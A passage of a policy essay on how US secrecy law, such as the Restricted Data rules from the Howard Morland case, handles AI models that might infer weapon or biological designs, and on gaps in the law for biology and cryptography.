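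Officials who ruled on a model's answers would risk revealing which ones are correct. Suppose a model offers ten different designs, only one is right, and nobody outside the weapons laboratories can tell which. If officials declare the right one to be Restricted Data, they confirm it, as the government confirmed Howard Morland's article by suing. To avoid that, they would have to restrict the nine false designs too, or say nothing.

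No such law covers biology or cryptography. Secrecy orders on patent applications don't help, because an attacker won't file one. The July 2026 US research policy exempts most purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents. Nextgov reports that the White House science office will instead convene agencies to monitor how AI and biology are developing together. Until Congress goes further, US law largely lets whoever runs a model decide whether to keep a newly inferred biological danger private.
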